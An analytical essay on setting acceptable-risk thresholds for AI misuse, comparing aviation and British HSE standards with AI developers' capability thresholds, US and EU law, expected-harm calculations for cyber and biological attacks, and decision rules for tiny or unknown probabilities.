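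Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is the least suitable number to borrow. By the rule of three, confirming it by observation would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, which they have measured over many years. AI developers have no such records for their safeguards. They also can't start from an observed rate of severe accidents, as the British regulators did, when the attack has never happened.

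The design also has to stay the same long enough for the data to be useful. An airliner may fly for decades, and its manufacturer has to reassess safety when modifying a system. An AI developer may replace its model within months, and outsiders can change a downloadable model without telling anyone.

An even bigger difference is that AI misuse involves attackers. The FAA's guidance covers external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of these events excludes sabotage. A stuck valve on one aircraft doesn't make valves stick on others, but once someone publishes a way to bypass a model's filter, the filter may fail for every attacker who reads about it. A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in a test can therefore start failing almost every time within hours.

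Britain's limits on individual risk don't suit this kind of threat either. Righetti's central values for a future with more capable AI imply about 34,000 deaths a year from epidemics started by lone attackers. Spread over 8 billion people, this is a yearly risk of about 1 in 240,000 per person, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the same estimate includes a 1.4% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average. That chance is 70 times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable.

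The 50-death limit at least accounts for the size of the event, but HSE designed it for a single industrial site, which a regulator can close. Righetti's baseline, which excludes the more capable AI, is already more than eight times the limit, and no developer can eliminate terrorism. An assessor would also have to decide whether the limit applied to one model, one company or the whole industry. If 20 companies each stayed just below it, their combined risk could be almost 20 times the limit. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as crushing in a sports crowd. An earlier British document on HSE's approach to nuclear risk also says that other industries needn't use precisely the same limits.

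The gross disproportion factor needs changing before anyone uses it for AI, because HSE counts costs to the company, including lost production, but not costs to the public. This makes sense for a chemical plant, where a new valve costs the neighbours nothing, but an AI filter can cost its users far more than it costs the developer. Suppose that each year a strict filter costs the developer £1 million, prevents £2 million of harm and costs honest users £10 million in lost usefulness. Under HSE's accounting, the developer would have to install it, even though society would be £9 million a year worse off.

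It would be better to subtract the users' losses from the harm prevented and then apply the factor to what is left. The strict filter would fail immediately. The biology filter in the earlier example prevented £2 million of harm and cost users £200,000, which leaves £1.8 million. With a factor of 2, the developer would have to pay up to £3.6 million for the filter, so it would have to install it at £3 million, even though the filter fails the ordinary net-benefit test at that price. Whether AI developers should face such a factor is a political choice. The case for it is that they, like the owners of a chemical plant, profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people.

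HSE also defends the factor as partial compensation for imprecise estimates. That argument is much weaker for AI misuse. A factor of 10 may cover the uncertainty in how often a chemical plant explodes, but Righetti's estimate of expected deaths was uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

### What an assessor can still borrow

A developer can apply the order of the aviation limits without the numbers, requiring stronger protection as the possible harm gets worse. This way, it doesn't have to claim to know that an attack has a one in a billion chance. For ordinary fraud, one filter and a way to close accounts may be enough. For the attack on hospitals, the developer could require at least two protections that work in different ways, with outside testing of both. Somebody still has to decide which harms belong in which class.

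The burden of proof in *Edwards* also carries over to AI. A developer knows more than anyone else about what its safeguards cost and how often they fail, so it makes sense for the developer to explain why it has rejected a measure. It shouldn't have to prove that nobody could ever misuse its model, because that is impossible. Asking why it has not done more, as chemical operators are asked, is a fairer test because it concerns one identifiable measure at a time. HSE also limits the duty to reasonably foreseeable hazards, which keeps critics from overwhelming a company with far-fetched ones.

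Developers can't justify leaving out a safeguard simply by pointing out that their competitors leave it out too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says that a practice may be universal in an industry and still fall short of good practice, and that good practice can go out of date as technology improves. Both warnings matter more in AI, where companies have had only a few years to find out which safeguards work. HSE also takes account of risk that a safety measure transfers to other people. If ventilation protects workers by blowing fumes over the neighbours, the company has to subtract the neighbours' added risk from the benefit. Likewise, a developer whose filter sends attackers to another model should subtract the added risk there from the filter's benefit.

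Guarding against single failures is probably the most valuable rule to borrow, and it matters more when there is an adversary. The assessor assumes that an attacker has already defeated one safeguard, then asks what would still stop the attack. This doesn't require estimating a probability, and it helps identify safeguards that only appear to be separate. Under the FAA's definition, several safeguards count as a single protection if one disguised request could defeat them all.

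A model with downloadable weights can't pass this test by itself because users can remove its safeguards, so the developer should check before release that there are protections outside the model, such as the hospitals' separate networks and backups.

Developers also need to check for hidden failures. A software update could disconnect a misuse monitor, and a week without alerts would look the same whether or not the monitor was working. A developer can send harmless test requests that the monitor should flag and check that a person receives the alert. If the monitor breaks once every 1,000 days on average, testing it daily keeps the chance that it is broken at any given moment to roughly 1 in 1,000 or less, while testing it every 100 days raises that chance to about 1 in 20.

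## The thresholds that AI developers and lawmakers apply to misuse

A risk threshold combines a size of harm with a maximum likelihood. Britain's limit for major industrial sites, for example, is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident with 50 deaths. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. One example is the ability to break into a company's network without human help. A developer can test for this without knowing how many people want to break into networks or what damage they would do.

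### Using one kind of threshold to set the other

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that risk thresholds are better in principle and capability thresholds are better in practice. Risk depends on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences as well as on a model's abilities, so a capability threshold can restrict a model that would do little harm. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a company that accepts ten expected deaths a year from cyberattacks but only one from biological attacks can see that it is being inconsistent. A company that sets its limit in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has measured is acceptable.

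The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and when honest estimates vary widely, outsiders will struggle to prove that the company's is wrong.

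Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold to decide on releases. Suppose a regulator accepts up to £10 million a year of added expected loss from attacks on hospitals. If five groups attempt such an attack each year and a successful attack costs £313 million on average, a model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.64 percentage points without exceeding that limit (£10 million ÷ (5 × £313 million)). The developer then looks for the test result at which a model would give that much help and uses it as the capability threshold.

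Since each of those inputs is uncertain, they think the risk estimate should inform the decision but not settle it. A company that exceeds a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of being automatically blocked from releasing the model. They would give risk thresholds more weight as the estimates improve.

The scope of a threshold matters as much as the number. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. A developer that sets a limit for each misuse scenario also has to consider how many scenarios there are, as with aircraft failures. The time period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological attack that takes years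 to prepare.

This compromise is sensible, but it only works if someone estimates how likely a capability is to lead to harm. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was.

### How three developers decide that safeguards are needed

The table summarises the lowest threshold for each danger in three companies' frameworks. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

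| Framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
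| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't quantify "severe". OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, which avoids the problem of a moving one.

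Developers often add safeguards because they can't rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did, and Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This is reasonable while the evidence on biological feasibility is unresolved, although the safeguards will have restricted honest users needlessly if the capability turns out to be absent.

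OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on cyber risk show what difference a written threshold makes. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, which led it to add safeguards and start a programme of access for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated network used to test both, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of that policy had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but set no threshold, and a rewrite in February 2026 dropped the category. Anthropic can still restrict a model for cyber reasons, but outsiders can't use the policy to check when it should.

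Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also doesn't specify which test results would count as crossing its biological thresholds. Once a model crosses the lower threshold, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It commits more firmly to keeping safeguards at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, controls on who is exempt from them, and rewards for people who find ways around them.

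A standard based on arguments can adapt as attackers change their methods, but somebody has to judge the arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. For example, a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. The same standard of argument applies to misuse, although that section didn't cover it.

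Capability thresholds can also be badly worded. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that "many models already" crossed its higher biological threshold if the text was read literally, but it thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind. The next month it rewrote the threshold to cover models that can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19. The new wording describes the danger more clearly, but setting a limit in advance is much less useful if the company can rewrite it once its models arguably exceed it.

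### How one developer argues that its risk is acceptable

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence about its models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. This comes closer to a full risk assessment than a capability test does. The chief executive and another senior employee make the final decision. Outside review is compulsory in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review.

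The August 2026 report revealed a failure that no capability test would have found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The added risk was probably small because contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, but anyone who assumed during that time that the filters covered all of Claude's users would have been wrong.

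The policy commits Anthropic to reporting such lapses, and here it did. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company hadn't silently left out the worst. Readers can't easily check that, because the company wrote the report about itself.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (Critical is the framework's top level) without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

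The clause allows for displacement, since blocked attackers may switch to the competitor's model. But it could lead companies to lower their standards together. Suppose companies A and B each block 95% of attackers, and company C releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Almost anyone A blocks can now try C, so A can weaken its filter to block only 65% and claim that overall risk has barely changed. B does the same. If C later starts blocking 95%, attackers can move to A and B, so C's improvement prevents little unless A and B restore their filters. Each company's decision was defensible given what the others were doing, but the public is worse off than before C released its model.

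Koessler and colleagues warned that the problem could arise even before a competitor acts. If companies are allowed to count the risk from models they expect others to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids this if the company applies it only to models that competitors have already released. The clause also requires OpenAI to stay ahead of the competitor, but this is weaker protection, because OpenAI could comply by blocking 65% of attackers when the competitor blocks 60%.

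Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy still requires it to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. That could raise standards, though Anthropic wouldn't necessarily delay a release to match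 the safeguard.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover risks that an AI model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California, the harm has to come from a single incident. Neither threshold includes a maximum probability, so they establish which harms a developer must consider but not how much risk is too much.

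The legal definition of "catastrophic risk" is also much broader than some developers' own. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. A hospital attack that killed 60 people would meet the legal definition but fall far short of Anthropic's. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a developer with a lax framework can easily comply.

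The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on deciding what risk is acceptable. Developers that sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They have to base the tiers on capabilities and may add risk estimates, which resembles the compromise Koessler and colleagues proposed. They also agree to leave a safety margin and to go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. But the developer still proposes where the acceptable tier ends.

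Three major proposals in the US Congress in late 2026 would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

### Turning a capability into expected harm

Companies' thresholds are hard to compare because some describe a model's abilities and others describe harm. Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the cyber thresholds into a single unit, dollars of added harm per year:

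**Added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success × exposure**

Exposure is the harm done under a given release condition, relative to the harm if the model were on sale to the public. Cybercrime costs the world an estimated $500 billion a year. The calculation divides this among ten kinds of attack and estimates what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords through deceptive messages, with an average loss of $10,000 per success. If AI adds 20% more attempts and 12% of those succeed, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The added harm for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion.

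| Release condition | Exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | About 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | About 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Almost 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compared these totals with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the added harm, leaving exposure at about 1.5% of its level under public access. In the table, only vetting customers or keeping the model inside the company achieves this.

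Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of the inputs are guesses. The $500 billion comes from outside research, and the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from Mythos Preview's results on a simulated network. They chose the rest themselves, including the number of extra attempts and every exposure figure. They also adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Their step-by-step calculation for one of the attacks on large companies gives a success rate of 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% they used.

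The result for public access holds even if these guesses change a lot. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled out all the added harm from the most common crimes, about $18 billion would remain. On the other hand, the calculation includes only extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of existing password thieves from 10% to 12%, that would add $16 billion.

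A bigger problem is the benchmark, because the $1 billion in SB 53 applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. One billion dollars is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so any tool that increased cybercrime by more than that would exceed the benchmark. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, which would rule out public access to much weaker models too. The calculation also leaves out the benefits to honest users. It therefore gives little reason to think that public access to Mythos Preview in particular would be unacceptable.

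The 1.5% figure is more useful as a guide to what auditors should ask. A developer that restricts a model to vetted customers should be able to show how often the vetting fails, how often attackers take over approved accounts, and whether anyone could steal the weights. Vetting would also fail Anterola and colleagues' test if it let through just over three times as much harm as they guessed.

They also propose a minimum cyber threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards. But one success in ten runs would still trigger them, since it gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. Requiring a lower limit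 above 5% would fix this, because a model would then need at least three successes in ten runs.

### Why the same method gives no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues set out the same multiplication for biological attacks but give no numbers. Analysts can check cybercrime estimates against actual losses, but there have been essentially no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times to provide a similar check.

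Anterola and colleagues looked for a test that models haven't already mastered, that several companies accept and that covers every stage of an attack, and found none. The closest are Anthropic's trials, in which people wrote plans with and without a model. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

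Multiplying the probabilities of the stages also understates the risk if an assessor overlooks a route. An attacker who can try two ways to complete a stage, each with an independent 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of completing it.

The paper describes what a future threshold would need, but doesn't give a figure. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and simulations would combine their estimates. The threshold might apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and if that help came at the practical stages that now stop most people rather than in planning alone.

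Withholding a number is defensible for a threshold that regulators might enforce, since a company could fairly object to a limit based on guesses. It is less helpful for deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, because even Righetti's wide range is more useful than no number. The contrast with cyber is also smaller than it looks, because the cyber exposure figures are guesses too.

### Who may accept a risk on other people's behalf

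Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because even perfect estimates wouldn't determine that. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. When a developer makes this decision, it exposes people who have never used its products to the risk.

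Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call regulators the most legitimate actors to set the limit, but encourage companies to start experimenting now. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Tiers*, after a meeting in Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They argue that companies have the technical knowledge to measure risk, but governments and the public should decide how much to accept. Competition gives companies a reason to cut corners, and the pressure is greatest for the most capable models, which also pose the most risk.

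Anthropic partly agrees, saying it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate. The practical disagreement is about what companies may do until then. Anthropic weighs its models' benefits against their risks, while Caputo and colleagues think risk tiers should focus on harm until benefits can be measured better. Ignoring benefits would lead to restrictions that do more harm than good. But a company that profits from a release has a conflict of interest in judging whether the benefits justify other people's risk, so its estimate of the benefits needs at least as much outside scrutiny as its estimate of the harm.

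If governments make the decision, it is still an open question how much control they should have over the safeguards themselves. Caputo and colleagues describe two options. A regulator could set a limit on risk and let each company find the cheapest way to stay below it, which rewards better safeguards but relies on the company's estimates. Or it could require particular safeguards, such as strong protection for model weights, whatever they cost. For now, requiring a safeguard seems better when it clearly works, because it is much easier to check that a company has installed it than to check a claim about the probability of an epidemic.

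Governments can also set the limit badly. Caputo and colleagues warn that companies may gain too much influence over their regulators, and a government represents only its own residents. An attack planned with an American model could kill people anywhere, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold may need to count harm worldwide. Even then, other countries' governments would have no say in how many deaths the limit allowed.

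## Deciding when the probability is tiny or unknown

A limit on risk is hard to apply when estimates of the probability differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, as they often do for attacks that have never happened. But many decisions only require knowing whether the probability is above or below a certain value.

### Break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs *C* a year and would avert an average loss of *A* if the harm occurred that year. If the yearly probability of the harm is *p*, the expected benefit is *p* × *A*. This exceeds the cost when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *A*, so:

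**Break-even probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ loss it would avert if the harm occurred**

A mitigation usually averts only part of the loss. An average attack in the hospital scenario costs £313 million. A filter that stops 40% of these attacks would avert an average of £125 million per attack, so at £3 million a year it breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 2.4%. The filter is worth buying if credible estimates of that chance run from 5% to 20%, but not if they run from 0.01% to 1%. More work is needed only if the range includes 2.4%, and it then has to establish only whether the chance is above or below that figure. Under ALARP, a gross disproportion factor of 3 would lower the break-even probability to 0.8%.

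The same arithmetic works for other unknowns. If everyone agrees that the chance of an attack is 5% but some people doubt how well the filter works, the filter is worth using as long as it stops at least 19% of attacks.

Break-even analysis can also mislead. "Surely the chance is more than 1 in 100,000" sounds reasonable about almost any scenario, including many that are far less likely than that. Experts should therefore give their estimates before anyone tells them the break-even figure. The method also fails if the potential loss is unlimited, because the break-even probability is then zero and mitigation looks justified at any cost.

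### Two estimates for a whole country

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They expect a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they assume it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

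At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so the package would save about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used at the time, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the package's cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the result doesn't depend on counting benefits to future generations.

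The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points matters most. Shulman and Thornley defend it with intuition rather than evidence, asking readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, which is roughly 3% of the 1.85% risk per decade that they derive from published estimates. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove about a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

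A package can also be worth its total cost even if one component isn't worth its own. In this package, a network to monitor American wastewater for new pathogens costs about $120 billion, while AI safety and governance cost at most $10 billion. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in 1 in 65,000 worlds, but this calculation doesn't show that it would do so.

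Their argument about ordinary pandemics is more convincing. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. This calculation uses an observed frequency, so nobody has to forecast an unprecedented event. An assessor of AI misuse can look for mitigations with similar benefits, such as hospital backups, which also help after ordinary ransomware attacks.

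Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a society should spend against extinction caused by AI, whether through misuse or through the AI systems themselves. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. How much of that to spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best level of spending satisfies:

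**Spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness × risk × value of life**

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious figures are a responsiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, which multiply to 1.8%.

The full model allows for diminishing returns. Its central case assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%.

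The results depend most on the size of the risk and how well spending reduces it. By Jones's approximation, spending in the central case is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.33%, so someone who estimates it at 0.1% should spend nothing. The 65% figure follows from the ranges Jones chose, such as a risk equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 2%, so it is not the probability that spending is justified.

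I find the doubt about effectiveness the hardest to answer.

One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and Jones doesn't list projects to spend it on. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari questions what the investment would consist of, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development.

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) questions the monetary value placed on a life. Governments may not treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and much of the benefit of one country's spending goes to other countries. American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure. But this measures what governments pay rather than what they should pay, and Chevalier acknowledges that voters may misjudge tiny probabilities.

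Both papers make a good case for spending much more if the risk is near 1% and money can reduce it. But they can't justify a particular filter or stockpile, because each measure needs its own estimate of effectiveness.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Multiplying probability by loss can give absurd advice when the probability is tiny and the loss is huge. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, which makes the expected gain 100 days. The wallet is worth one day to Pascal, and he hands it over because he values every extra day equally, without limit.

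Someone seeking money to prevent an imagined AI catastrophe could use the same trick by adding victims to the story. As one defence, an assessor should estimate the probability of the specific death toll claimed instead of using the same probability for every size of harm. Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue, when he thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100, but he later forgets to do so.

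Counting only people alive today also limits the loss. At HSE's value for a fatality, the death of all 8 billion would cost about £18,000 trillion, so removing a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of it is worth £18. Even if the true loss were a thousand times larger, removing that chance would be worth only £18,000.

This limit disappears for anyone who also counts all the people who might live in the future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future rather than to magic. Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of their main argument partly because counting them in full could require extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

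Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem extends beyond expected value. In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything is less than 1 in 10²¹.

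There are three ways to respond, and each has an unwelcome result:

- A *reckless* theory accepts all the trades, giving up a certain benefit for almost no chance of a vast one.
- A *timid* theory refuses some trade, however much larger the new payoff is, to avoid a tiny fall in probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

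Maximizing expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit. Setting a limit makes the rule timid, which also has strange effects. If enough good lives already existed in distant galaxies, total value could be so near the limit that saving lives here would hardly matter.

Most of the estimates for AI misuse lie between about 0.01% and a few per cent, far above the probabilities in these stories. The paradox is still a reason to distrust arguments that depend on one-in-a-quadrillion chances. Such an argument is usually far more likely to contain an error than the event is to happen, so the decision should rest on something else.

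### Why a fixed cutoff fails

Ignoring any probability below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, makes the decision depend on how people describe the risk. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, and an attack on one of 100 hospitals has a 1 in 2,000 chance. The government would consider that risk, but if it assessed each hospital separately, it would ignore 100 risks of 1 in 200,000, even though the overall danger is the same.

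Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix called tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores only the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold. Splitting a risk into smaller ones no longer causes it to be ignored, because the rule adds up the probabilities of everything at least as bad. But with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a government would give almost no weight to a 1 in 1,200 chance of the worst epidemic on its list, whether that epidemic killed 10,000 people or a billion. Beckstead and Thomas consider the rule an especially implausible form of timidity.

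Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that any probability threshold below which risks may be ignored either leaves out risks that matter, even the certain death of a person, or can't be used by people with ordinary abilities and information. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to defend the idea by measuring risk by how abnormal an event would be instead of how probable it is. This seems a poor fit for catastrophes, since the worst ones are often the most abnormal.

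A cutoff is still useful for saving time. If a full assessment costs £50,000 and the expected loss is plainly below £1,000 a year, the assessor can stop. Before stopping, they should group all the scenarios that the same measure would prevent.

### When the expected loss has no limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, identified a problem known as the dismal theorem. Past experience contains little information about extreme disasters, so analysts are uncertain about the shape of the probability distribution as well as the outcome. Allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution a "fat" tail. If harm grows quickly enough as outcomes get worse, the expected loss is infinite.

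Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version. Let *c* be the consumption that people have left after a disaster. As *c* approaches zero, its probability density shrinks in proportion to *c*ᵏ, while the loss of welfare grows in proportion to 1/*c*^(α−1), where α measures aversion to risk and is greater than 1. The expected loss is finite only if:

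**k + 2 − α > 0**

With *k* = 1.5 and α = 2.5, the left side is 1, so the loss is finite. With *k* = 1 and α = 3.5, it is −0.5, so the loss is infinite. So a fat tail makes the loss infinite only if the harm also grows fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities.

Nordhaus thinks the assumptions behind an infinite loss are too strong. They imply that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Historical collapses in national consumption also don't appear to have a tail fat enough to produce an infinite loss. Most importantly, the theorem contains no policy choice. If no measure could prevent the very worst disasters, they give no reason to choose one measure over another.

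Weitzman avoids an infinite result by putting a finite value on preventing the end of civilisation, much like the value of preventing a fatality. The result then depends heavily on that value. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem.

For a decision about one mitigation, Nordhaus has the better argument, because only the loss that the measure would prevent matters. Weitzman's warning about ignoring the tail is still useful, and Nordhaus describes a way to check for that mistake. Planners deciding how far from an earthquake fault to build can repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes and see whether the recommended distance stops changing. Similarly, an assessor who assumed that an epidemic would kill at most 10 million people could try 100 million, then a billion. If the verdict keeps changing, it depends mainly on the maximum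 the assessor chose.

### Rules that rely less on probability

Some decision rules rely less on probability or ignore it. Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND helped develop, tests each option under many sets of assumptions and looks for one that does reasonably well under most of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms. Under this principle, regulators take special care to prevent a catastrophe even if they can't estimate its probability, but they still consider the costs of their precautions and any new dangers those precautions create.

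An invented example shows how their advice can differ. An attack would cause £1 billion of damage. There is a 6% chance that it is feasible and, if it is, a 5% chance each year that it happens. A filter costs £2 million a year and would halve the damage. Restricting the model to vetted customers costs £15 million a year and would cut the damage by 90%. The table shows the yearly cost of each option plus the expected damage.

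| Option | If the attack is infeasible | If it is feasible | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | £0 | £50 million | £3 million |
| Filter | £2 million | £27 million | £3.5 million |
| Vetted customers only | £15 million | £20 million | £15.3 million |

Expected value favours no new measure. Maximin favours vetting, because if the attack happens, the total cost is £115 million with vetting, £502 million with the filter and £1 billion with neither. Maximin would favour vetting even if the chance of feasibility were one in a billion. Lashkari describes a milder version, which calculates expected value using the worst probability in a plausible range. If that range includes the 5% yearly chance, this version also favours vetting, so whoever sets the top of the range effectively decides whether to adopt it.

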